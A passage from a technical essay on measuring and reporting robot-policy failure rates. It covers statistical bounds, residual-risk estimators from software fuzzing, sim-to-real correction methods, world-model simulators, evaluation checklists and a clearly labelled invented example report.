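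A developer could also forecast a continuous quantity, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and a person's hand, which gives information even when nothing has failed. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does something similar for software, estimating the risk that a longer run would find a larger difference between outputs than any seen so far. Such forecasts help when a danger grows gradually, but not when a failure appears suddenly, such as one triggered by a shiny tray.

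### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

A developer who has grouped a few failures by kind can estimate the chance that the next rollout will reveal a new kind. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like an ecologist's search for undiscovered species. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 3,000 random rollouts produce six kinds of failure, three of which occur only once, the estimated chance is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

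When a fuzzer has found no bugs, researchers use the rate at which tests reach new code as an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input triggers a bug. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the Good–Turing estimate of this rate can be far too high. In its example, the 100th test enters an unexplored part of the program, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by the 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

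When a robot policy has passed every random rollout, the ordinary upper bound is simpler than the species method and doesn't depend on how anyone groups behaviours. The species method becomes useful once there are failures to group.

Both estimators assume that the tests come from a fixed distribution, but an adversarial search keeps changing what it tries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during a guided search, so an estimate based on the whole run may understate the chance of a discovery on the next test. The paper proposes corrected estimators, and *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) studies how well the first part of a run predicts the later rate of discovery. Robot developers can avoid the problem by estimating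 the chance of a new kind of failure from a separate set of random rollouts.

### A guarantee for an unsuccessful search

Most search methods provide no way to interpret a search that uses up its budget without finding a failure. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how much of the search space could still contain failures.

Part-X needs a margin for each run that measures how narrowly it passed or failed, such as the distance between the ball and the rim of the basket, counted as negative if the ball misses. It divides the space of scenarios into boxes, runs some simulations in each, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction. Part-X classifies a box as safe if even the pessimistic prediction is positive throughout it, and as failing if even the optimistic prediction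 is negative throughout it. It splits the remaining boxes and tests them again until the budget runs out or the boxes become too small to split. It then reports the share of the space that fails, with confidence bounds.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The same scenario must always give the same result. A policy that builds its movements from random noise meets this condition only if the developer fixes the evaluation seed. Every setting must have a lower and an upper limit, the margin must change smoothly except at isolated jumps, and the Gaussian process must describe each box reasonably well. Even then, the share of the space that fails equals the failure rate only if every scenario is equally likely.

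ARCH-COMP's results give good reason to be cautious about upper bounds of zero. One requirement was that each of five simulated cars keep a minimum distance from the next. With a fixed input format, Part-X found violations in all ten of its runs, yet its 95% upper bound on the failing share was zero. Random testing found violations of the same requirement in six of ten runs, or about once in 1,400 simulations. On another requirement for the same cars, Part-X found no violations and again gave an upper bound of zero, while a program called ForeSee found a violation in eight of ten runs.

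The likely cause is the number of dimensions. The inputs in these tasks consist of 40 numbers, and halving each number's range once would create about a trillion boxes, while Part-X had 2,000 simulations. Doing the same with the 25 scenario settings that Zhao and colleagues varied would create 34 million boxes. The method is more plausible for a robot test with two or three settings, such as the strength and direction of a push.

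*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) offers an alternative that also uses Gaussian processes to divide the space, but bases its guarantee on conformal inference, which turns prediction errors on sampled cases into an interval. The developer can choose the confidence level regardless of the number of samples, but a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

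### Units of budget

"No failures in 3,200 rollouts" and "no failures in 20 GPU-hours" can describe the same search. Each unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | How often the search tried the policy | Length of each rollout, and work done between rollouts |
| Simulator steps | Total simulated experience | Computing time used by the policy and the optimiser |
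| Arithmetic operations | Computation, whatever the hardware | Robot time and people's time |
| GPU-hours | Computation actually paid for | Differences between chips and software |
| Money | Whether an attack is affordable | Changes in prices, and free labour |
| Hours of human work | Tuning and expertise | How skilled the people were |

The same simulation limit can allow different amounts of effort. ARCH-COMP's limit of 1,500 simulations normally applies to each requirement, but one program shared 1,500 among all the requirements for a given system. The program that asks a language model for suggestions counted only the suggestions it simulated, not those it discarded. The team behind another program, ATheNA, studied each system and wrote a separate hint for every requirement, such as keeping the throttle high for the first 17 seconds, and the simulation count doesn't include that work.

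Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure attack effort in arithmetic operations because these don't depend on the hardware and can be converted to GPU-hours or money. But the number of operations also rises with model size. In their tests, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 14 times as much computation, and most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from size. A robot developer who switches to a bigger policy would see the same effect.

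Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the system under attack, because each call gives the system's owner another chance to notice the attack. They subtract up to 0.2 from each success, depending on how many of the allowed extra calls the attack used, and report the result next to the plain success rate. On one model, a gradient attack's score fell from 54% to 45.3%. For an attack that rewrites its prompts, however, the adjusted score was exactly four-fifths of the plain rate on all three models, as it would be if every success had received the full penalty, so the adjustment adds no information there beyond the choice of 0.2. They ran each attack only once per request, so their scores don't show how much the number of calls varies between runs.

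A robot developer can report the number of rollouts, simulator steps and GPU-hours for each search seed, along with the type of chip. Human work is harder to measure, but a log of the hours spent choosing settings, writing hints and discarding failed versions of the search would help. If an engineer spent two weeks tuning the search against the old policy and then ran it unchanged against the new one, the new policy faced a weaker attack, even though both searches used 3,200 rollouts.

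## Whether a failure rate carries over to other conditions and real robots

A failure rate describes one scenario distribution and, in most robot papers, one simulator. The buyer's warehouse will have different lighting and objects, and its friction will be real instead of simulated. Scenarios may come up more or less often there than in the test, and the same scenario may end differently on a real robot.

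### How far a bound stretches

Let t(s) be the probability of scenario s in the test, u(s) its probability in use, and f(s) the probability that the policy fails in it. If no scenario is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, then u(s) ≤ c × t(s) for every s, and

failure rate in use = Σ u(s) f(s) ≤ c Σ t(s) f(s) = c × failure rate in the test.

An upper confidence bound stretches by the same factor, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 2% when c is 20. (c is the largest importance weight needed to convert the test into the conditions of use.)

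The real failure rate can rise by the same factor as the share of picks made in a difficult condition. Suppose 2% of test picks were in shadow, but 40% of picks at a customer's table are. A policy that fails in 5% of shadowed picks and never elsewhere has a failure rate of 0.1% in the test and 2% at that table, a 20-fold increase.

*Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner, 2019) compares this ratio with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The ratio gives a useful limit for any event, however rare, while total variation distance only adds a fixed amount to the original bound. At a distance of 1%, a failure-rate bound of 0.1% becomes 1.1%, and more testing cannot bring it below 1%.

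A weakness of the ratio c is that it multiplies across conditions. If five independent conditions each include a value that is twice as common in use as in the test, c is 2^5 = 32. If a scenario occurs in use but never in the test, c is infinite and gives no bound. For example, if a customer has a shiny tray on the table in 1% of picks and the test had no trays, the developer can only assume that all of those picks fail and add the full 1% to the failure rate.

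Extra tests of rare conditions can keep the bound from growing so much. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked this out for nuclear protection systems, which have to shut down a reactor in several kinds of emergency. If every test succeeds, their 95% bound is

ln 20 × the largest value of (share of a class in use ÷ number of tests in that class).

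Their example has 3,000 successful tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. The bound on the failure rate is 0.10% if each class is as common in use as in the test. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, c is 51 and the formula gives 5.1% (an exact calculation gives 4.0%). Adding 300 tests in that class, which increases the total by a tenth, lowers the bound to 0.22%. A robot developer who doesn't know how dark customers' tables will be should therefore run extra shadowed scenarios, which takes far fewer tests than enlarging the whole test set.

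### Choosing and publishing the distribution

Readers can calculate c only if they know the test distribution. The report should give the range of each condition, the probabilities within it, any exclusions, and a program that others can run to sample test scenarios.

Such a description can be short, as in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023). In their test, a simulated hand turns over an egg with density drawn uniformly from 700 to 1,200 kg/m³ and sliding friction drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2. They give similar ranges for two other kinds of friction. A reader whose eggs have sliding friction spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 can work out from these ranges that c is 4 for this condition. The test gives no bound for an egg with sliding friction of 0.7, because that value is outside the tested range.

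The program specifies details that a list of ranges omits, such as whether heavy objects also tend to be large. If the developer also publishes each rollout's scenario and outcome, readers can reweight the results for their own site, as with Kim's simulated picks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this reweighting for existing collections of tests.

The probabilities can come from uniform ranges, records of use, or expert judgement. Uniform ranges are the easiest to state and reproduce, but someone has to choose the limits, and widening the friction range to include oily objects raises the failure rate of an unchanged policy. Uniform ranges also produce many unusual scenarios. With ten independent conditions, 65% of scenarios have at least one value in the outermost tenth of its range, whereas real conditions often cluster near the middle.

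Records of actual use are usually more realistic, and O'Kelly and colleagues took their traffic distribution from such records. But if a log of 3,000 independent picks contains no shiny trays, they could still appear in up to 0.1% of picks, by the same calculation as for a test without failures. If the policy fails whenever it sees a shiny tray, these failures could double a failure-rate bound of 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which analyses how to certify very low failure rates in software, assumes that the distribution of use is known exactly and leaves the uncertainty of an estimated distribution to later work.

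A new site has no records, so the developer has to ask people who know similar sites. Their estimates can be far off for rare conditions. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, experts put a condition's probability at one in a million, but their estimate could be off by one in 10,000, which could raise the failure-rate bound about a hundredfold.

A developer could reasonably use uniform ranges to compare results between laboratories, a customer's records to support a claim about that customer's site, and experts to list rare conditions that need extra tests. Once the robot is installed, the developer can check the assumed distribution against its log. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes this for software, with an upper bound on risk that changes as the observed pattern of use changes.

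Developers also remove scenarios they consider impossible, such as a ball beyond the arm's reach, often with good reason. Some now leave part of this decision to an AI model. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of a robot's table to show new conditions. A vision-language model chose the best of four edits, or discarded the scene if none showed the requested change. This keeps bad pictures out of the test. But if the editing program often fails on cluttered tables, the test will contain few of them, and the policy may fail on those tables.

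The report should therefore state the rule for exclusions and the share of scenarios removed. If a developer excludes 3% of scenarios and has a bound of 0.1% for the rest, the bound for all scenarios is 3.1% until someone shows that the excluded ones can't occur. Developers should also apply the rule before running the policy. Checking only the failures for physics errors can lower the measured failure rate but not raise it, because errors that turned a bad grasp into a success stay in the results.

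### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A failure rate measured in simulation will be wrong if the simulator gets the outcomes wrong, even when the test conditions follow the right distribution. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a low-cost arm, every policy did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than in reality. When paired runs had different outcomes, the simulated robot succeeded and the real one failed in 57 cases, and the reverse happened in 10. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place.

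*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that measures and corrects such errors.

1. Draw many scenarios at random from the stated distribution and build each one in the simulator.
2. Run the policy in all of them and average its simulated scores.
3. Choose a few of the scenarios at random, set them up on the real robot, and run the policy there too.
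4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
5. Add this average difference to the simulated average.
6. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both averages.

In one experiment, a policy trained only to pick up a tomato was tested on picking up other objects, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. On 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, its average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Its average simulated score over these and 700 more objects was about 0.175, and adding the difference as a correction gives an estimate of 0.233 for real performance. The 90% interval for this estimate was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 using the 60 real results alone.

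If the scenarios come from the stated distribution, the interval is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, because the real trials reveal the simulator's errors. An inaccurate simulator only makes the interval wider. The table shows when the method reduced the number of real trials needed.

| Policy | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
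|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

SureSim helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. In the last row, π0 nearly always succeeded and the simulator could not predict its few poor results, so adding simulated trials did not help.

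This seriously limits SureSim's use for showing a low failure rate. When each run either succeeds or fails, the variance of the real results is close to the failure rate, and the variance of the differences is roughly the share of pairs in which the robot and simulator disagree. For a policy that fails once in 100 picks, SureSim helps only if they disagree in fewer than about one scene in 100. In *SO-101 Bench*, they disagreed in 9% to 44% of paired runs. SureSim is therefore more useful for mediocre policies than for those nearly ready to sell.

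The experiments also departed from the first step of the method. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects with digital copies and took the additional simulated objects from a public collection, after removing kinds with no real counterpart, such as plates. In the four-position test, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The additional objects may have been harder, and the correction can't remove such a difference because it compares the robot and the simulator only on the paired objects. The researchers note that no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists yet.

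### How well simulated evaluations predict real ones

Building a physics simulation takes a lot of work, so several groups have tried to predict real performance from generated images or video.

Majumdar and colleagues predict the failure rate in a new condition without having the policy perform the task. They give the policy the edited photographs and measure how far its internal representation of each one lies from those of familiar scenes. They set a distance threshold so that the share of ordinary scenes above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited scenes above that threshold.

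The researchers tested two policies on a real arm under 12 changed conditions, with at least 20 trials of each. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt one policy far more than having a person stand nearby. That policy's success rate fell from about 65% to 10% with the changed table height and barely changed with the person there. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The researchers consider this roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials, but by a simple calculation, chance explains an average error of at most about 10 points, so it probably doesn't fully explain the 19-point error. The method also can't detect changes that don't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object.

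In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran whole tasks in generated video. They adapted the video model Veo to predict what a robot's four cameras would see after each movement, and the policy acted on these predicted images. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For one policy tested under different kinds of change, such as new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86.

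The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both happened again when the team set up the scenes with real props. This is a good way to find hazards without hurting anyone, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, because an AI model had selected scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. The paper also doesn't report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality or how many real ones the simulator missed.

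Newer video simulators, often called world models, have smaller errors, though some studies, including *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026), check them only against a physics simulator. *PrimeSim* also tested a rival model.

| Evaluation | Compared with | Correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, first policy | Real arm | 0.8 (ranks) | 10 points |
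| Majumdar and colleagues, second policy | Real arm | 0.7 (ranks) | 19 points |
| Gemini Robotics Team, one policy | Real arms | 0.86 (rates) | Predictions too low |
| *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 1.00 (ranks) | 2.8 points |
| Rival model in *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 0.90 (ranks) | 8.3 points |
| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | 0.94 (ranks) | 7.1 points |

A simulator's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, the correlation would be perfect. The rival model in *PrimeSim* ranked eight policies fairly well but underestimated the three best by 12 to 18 points. The earlier models tested for *DreamTrue* erred in the other direction, sometimes showing a completed task after a failed grasp. A developer therefore can't assume simulated success rates are always too high or always too low.

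Correlations also depend on the choice of policies. Success rates in the *PrimeSim* test ran from 29% to 85%, and policies that far apart are much easier to rank than policies between 99% and 99.5%. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real robots for six policies. Its model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to generated images, a process in which small errors can build up.

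Adversarial retraining makes it harder to rank policies in simulation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. A policy retrained in a simulator on failures found there could do either, so the developer should run trials on real robots with both the original and the retrained policy.

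None of these results show that a simulator can predict rare failures. The Gemini Robotics Team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction for its ordinary tests. With one run of each, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have only an 8% chance of appearing. Small simulator errors can also produce far more false failures than there are real ones. If the real robot fails in 0.1% of picks and the simulator adds false failures in another 2%, about 95% of the simulated failures will be false.

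### Bounds smaller than the simulator's error

Some researchers report simulated failure rates far smaller than any simulator error they could have measured. O'Kelly and colleagues, for example, estimated a few dangerous events per 100,000 simulated drives. Badithela and colleagues, whose team includes O'Kelly, now caution that guarantees from simulation can be biased because real conditions are hard to model, and they regard real trials as the standard.

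Vincent and colleagues account for the simulator's error by assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so the bound for the real robot is the simulated bound plus α. With α at 5%, 3,000 simulated rollouts without a failure give a bound of 5.1%, and three million give 5.0001%. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. One remedy, in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), is to measure the gap on the robot, add disturbances of that size to the simulator, and test the controller there.

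A simulator can be evidence about untried cases only if we assume some limit on its error in those cases. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves this for methods that predict where a robot could end up. If nothing limits the model's error outside the observed cases, a method that never gives a false guarantee must either give no guarantee or allow for an arbitrarily wide range of outcomes.

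Developers who rely on simulation can reply that a single α is too crude. A simulator that models a sliding plastic bin inaccurately may still predict very well whether the arm will hit the table. Two policies tested in the same simulator are also subject to some of the same errors, so the measured difference between them may be more accurate than either rate. This argument has some merit, and *SO-101 Bench* found that comparisons between policies carried over to the real arm. But its simulator overstated the performance of some policies by 9 points and others by 31, so the errors cancel only partly, and a small gain in simulation could easily be a loss on the real robot.

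*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that needs neither an assumed value for α nor the matched pairs that SureSim uses. It uses the same kind of evidence value that Snyder and colleagues use to compare policies, but keeps a separate one for each possible average score of the robot and rules out a score once the evidence against it reaches 20. Only real trials change the evidence. Simulators help decide how much to bet on the next result, so a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid. In the paper's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, not including SureSim, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

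This saves trials when estimating average scores, but it can't produce a very low failure-rate bound. Each successful trial can multiply the evidence against a failure rate of p by at most 1/(1 − p), so n successes can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − p)^n. That limit reaches 20, the threshold for 95% confidence, when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is also the standard equation for a run with no failures. Fifty real successes therefore can't give a bound below 5.8%, even with a perfect simulator.

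Measuring α has a similar limit. To show with 95% confidence that the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails in at most 0.1% of scenarios, a developer would need about 3,000 real trials with no such case. If the real robot succeeded in all 3,000, those trials alone would give a failure-rate bound of 0.1%.

A limit on the ratio of real to simulated failure rates would be more useful than α, because a low simulated rate would then imply a low real one. But estimating that ratio takes a fair number of real failures, and a reliable policy produces few. The sceptics are therefore right about absolute rates, and a developer should report simulated and real results separately, for example "at most 0.001% in simulation, and at most 5.8% on the real robot after 50 trials without a failure".

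## A complete evaluation report, worked through with numbers

Readers need to know which policies, searches and scenarios produced the separate simulated and real failure rates to interpret them. Two published checklists from different fields together cover most of this information, with little overlap.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives guidelines for evaluating image classifiers, written after other researchers had broken most published defences. Under its guidelines, the developer states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, then designs attacks against that particular defence. The report includes accuracy without an attack and every attack's settings, and the developer releases the code and the model. Several checks can reveal a faulty attack. For example, doubling its iterations should not raise its success rate, and the attack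 should work against an undefended model.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. For example, an appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers each item, but its entry on the threat model mostly lists features the defence lacks, such as a detector, and leaves out the attacker's goal and the permitted changes.

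The other checklist is for tests on real robots. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing detailed success criteria before the trials and having someone who didn't write them score the runs. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two scored the run as a failure and one as a success.

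They also recommend alternating between policies without telling the scorer which one is running, reporting counts as well as percentages, and describing the failures. Testers should match the starting positions of objects, which can also reveal unnoticed changes in the laboratory. One of their shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all eight runs from the same positions.

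Newer proposals extend one list or the other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, adds the minimum trial counts that Kress-Gazit and colleagues left out. It proposes 100 real and 200 simulated rollouts per policy, task and condition, or 57 matched pairs if the aim is only to compare two policies. Nobody has yet run the full protocol.

| Item | Carlini and colleagues | Kress-Gazit and colleagues | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
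|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge and permitted changes | Yes | No | Ranges of disturbances only |
| Attack designed for the system under test | Yes | No | No |
| Search iterations and restarts | Yes | No | No |
| Success criterion written in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting conditions | No | Yes, and their relation to training | Yes |
| Number of trials | No | Yes, without a minimum | Yes, with a minimum |
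| Statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several training seeds | No | No | Three |

For attacks, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends searching over object positions, layouts and lighting instead of averaging over a fixed set, but its four-step protocol gives no trial counts. Ma and colleagues recommend also publishing GPU-hours, retries, exclusion rules and file checksums. Checksums let readers confirm that they have the files the developer tested, which matters because *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that eight of 63 papers with readable code had released a setting that differed from the one in print.

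### An invented report

The report below combines these lists. The robot, the policies and all the results are invented. An arm moves small objects from a tray to a basket, and its developer has retrained the policy on failures found by an earlier search. The last column shows which entries are the minimum for a small laboratory and which additional ones are needed to claim that the robot is ready for use.

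| Entry | Invented content | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions | Old and retrained, with checksums; both files frozen on 1 March | Minimum |
| Success | The named object is in the basket within 30 seconds, at the first attempt | Minimum |
| Permitted changes | Object positions within reach, lamp brightness and angle, camera shifts up to 2 cm; no patches or pushes | Minimum |
| Attacker access | Knows how the developer retrained the policy and sees the result of each rollout, but not the network's internal values | Minimum |
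| Search method | CMA-ES over 12 settings, guided by the object's final distance from the basket; three days of work to adapt it to the retrained policy | Minimum |
| Successful search run | Finds a feasible scenario in which the policy fails at least 8 of 10 new rollouts | Minimum |
| Search budget | 20 runs of 1,000 rollouts per policy (100 GPU-hours each), plus 6,000 rollouts (30 GPU-hours) on abandoned versions of the search | Minimum |
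| Seeds and restarts | 20 listed search seeds, up to four restarts within each run's 1,000 rollouts, a new evaluation seed for every rollout, one training seed | Minimum |
| Stopping rule | Every search run uses all 1,000 rollouts; numbers of other trials fixed in advance | Minimum |
| Scenario distribution | Published sampling program; for example, the lamp is low in 2% of scenarios and the object is dark in 10% | Minimum |
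| Held-out tests | 3,000 simulated scenarios and 50 real layouts, drawn on 2 March and used once per policy | Minimum |
| Exclusions | 41 of 3,041 simulated scenarios, before any rollout, because the object was out of reach; one real trial of the retrained policy, repeated after a camera cable came loose | Minimum |
| Longer search | The unsuccessful runs against the retrained policy, continued to 2,000 rollouts each (85 GPU-hours) | Deployment |
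| Training compute | 400 GPU-hours for retraining; the supplier does not report pretraining | Deployment |
| Attack by an outside team | Not done | Deployment |
| Failures by condition and severity | Not yet analysed | Deployment |
| Operating record | None yet | Deployment |

The "not done" entries are useful because they show readers what is missing. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes a sample report card for OpenVLA that similarly marks adaptation trials, resets and robot time as not reported. The paper's checklist also separates trials used to improve a policy from those used to evaluate it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI tests in general, likewise accepts partly completed records.

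The developer ran the same tests on both policies. All bounds are exact one-sided 95% bounds, calculated with the Beta formula.

| Test | Old policy | Upper bound | Retrained policy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful search runs | 16 of 20 | 93% | 3 of 20 | 34% |
| Failures in random simulated scenarios | 21 of 3,000 | 1.0% | 2 of 3,000 | 0.21% |
| Failures in real trials | 4 of 50 | 17.4% | 1 of 50 | 9.1% |

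### What each result supports

The report includes a new search because old failure scenarios can't reveal weaknesses that retraining introduced. If both policies were equally easy to attack, the chance of results as uneven as 16 and 3 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The developer adapted the search to the retrained policy, so the gap is unlikely to come from using a search that suited only the old policy.

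As in the shadowed-table example, one failed rollout isn't enough to count the search as successful. At a failure rate of 2 in 3,000, 1,000 random rollouts include at least one failure almost half the time.

The 34% applies to one more run of this search. If each run has a 15% chance of finding a failure, ten runs will find at least one 80% of the time.

When the developer continued the 17 unsuccessful runs to 2,000 rollouts, two more found a failure, which makes five successful runs out of 20 and raises the bound to 46%. The search therefore fails the doubling check from Carlini and colleagues, and the developer should always state the 1,000-rollout budget next to the 34% bound.

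**Random simulated scenarios.** Both policies ran in the same 3,000 scenarios. The old policy alone failed in 20, the retrained policy alone failed in one, and both failed in one. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 1 would occur about twice in 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that the retrained policy fails less often in the simulator, even though it failed in one scenario where the old policy succeeded.

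The comparison depends on both policies having started from the same states, which the developer should confirm from the logs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation with the LeRobot software in which four parallel simulations should have used starting states 4, 5, 6 and 7 but received 20, 5, 22 and 7 because episodes ended at different times.

The 0.21% covers only feasible scenarios. A customer whose tray can hold objects out of the arm's reach should add the percentage of picks that target such objects.

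In the real trials, the old policy failed four times and the retrained one once, each time on a different layout. If the policies were equally good, five failures would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. These trials therefore provide little evidence of improvement.

The 50 trials also give a slight reason to doubt the simulator, because at least one failure would occur only 10% of the time if the real failure rate were 0.21%. Counting the repeated trial as a failure would raise the bound from 9.1% to about 12%.

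Each of the retrained policy's three bounds has 95% confidence on its own. For 95% confidence that all three hold together, the bounds rise to about 40%, 0.26% and 11.5%.

| Test | A sentence the result supports | A tempting sentence it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search | "With 95% confidence, a 1,000-rollout run of this search finds a repeatable failure at most 34% of the time." | "The policy resists 85% of attacks." |
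| Random simulated scenarios | "With 95% confidence, the policy fails in at most 0.21% of feasible simulated scenarios from the stated distribution." | "The robot drops at most one object in 476." |
| Real trials | "The robot failed on one of 50 real layouts, so its failure rate could be as high as 9.1% (95% bound)." | "Retraining cut real failures by 75%." |

The developer used only one training seed, so all these results describe this retrained policy and not the retraining method.

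### A smaller report and a fuller one

A small laboratory can fill in every minimum entry with smaller tests. For each policy, it could run five searches, 300 random scenarios and 20 real layouts, which takes 10,600 simulated rollouts and 40 real ones in total. The simulations take 53 GPU-hours at the invented developer's speed, and the real trials take about half a day at the pace of Cowling's ball-picking tests.

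If the retrained policy never fails in testing, the upper bounds on its failure rate are 1.0% in simulation and 13.9% on the real arm. Five successful searches against the old policy and none against the new one would also be good evidence that retraining made this attack harder. These results would support modest claims in a research paper, but they can't show that an arm is fit for a warehouse.

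A developer who wants to make that claim should set limits before testing. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) recommends basing them on the consequences of failure and the expected workload. At 1,000 picks a day, a failure rate of 0.21% means about two failures a day, which may be acceptable for dropped sponges but not for broken glass. The survey also proposes a record for deployed hands that includes attempts, operating hours, human takeovers per hour, repairs and downtime. Like the RAVE checklist for driverless cars, this record lets readers divide failures by the amount of use.

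The invented developer isn't ready to make a deployment claim. No outside team has attacked the policy, and it has no operating record. The report sets no acceptance limits and doesn't distinguish a dropped object from a collision with a person.

### Cost

Robot researchers often say they can't run more trials. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for robots that work near people, used 20 trials for each combination of task, model and condition, and reported no error bars. The paper argues that running enough extra physical rollouts to estimate variance formally would take too many resources, and that its trials systematically cover representative set-ups.

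Systematic coverage is a sensible use of 20 trials and may well reduce the variation between repeated tests. But the objection applies only to narrow intervals, which require more trials. The researchers could have computed an interval from the 20 trials they already had. It would have been wide, and readers need to know that before comparing two models.

Most of the other minimum entries also take little work, because the developer already has the seeds, settings and rollout counts and only needs to save them. The number of real trials is a more serious problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks under its protocol takes 942 real rollouts, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring.

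Automation can reduce the labour. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and judges success automatically. One installation completed about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing episodes in a day, with three human interventions. Its developers deployed a success detector once its accuracy exceeded 95%. That accuracy may be enough to compare mediocre policies, but a detector that is wrong in several per cent of trials can't measure a 1% failure rate unless people check its results.

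Sequential tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from success or failure alone and 18 from graded scores, using the method of Snyder and colleagues. A small laboratory could use a sequential test to choose between policies and keep its remaining robot time for a fixed-size test of the chosen policy.

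### Tuning to the published test

If a developer publishes the full test, other developers can train for it, which is a serious risk with fixed scenes. LIBERO-PRO (Gao and colleagues) changed the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings in the LIBERO tasks. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time then scored 0.0%. Some repeated the same movements even when the input had changed, which suggests they had memorised them.

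Keeping the entire test secret would prevent this, but readers couldn't tell what the failure rate refers to. A better approach, used in cryptography, is to publish the method and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

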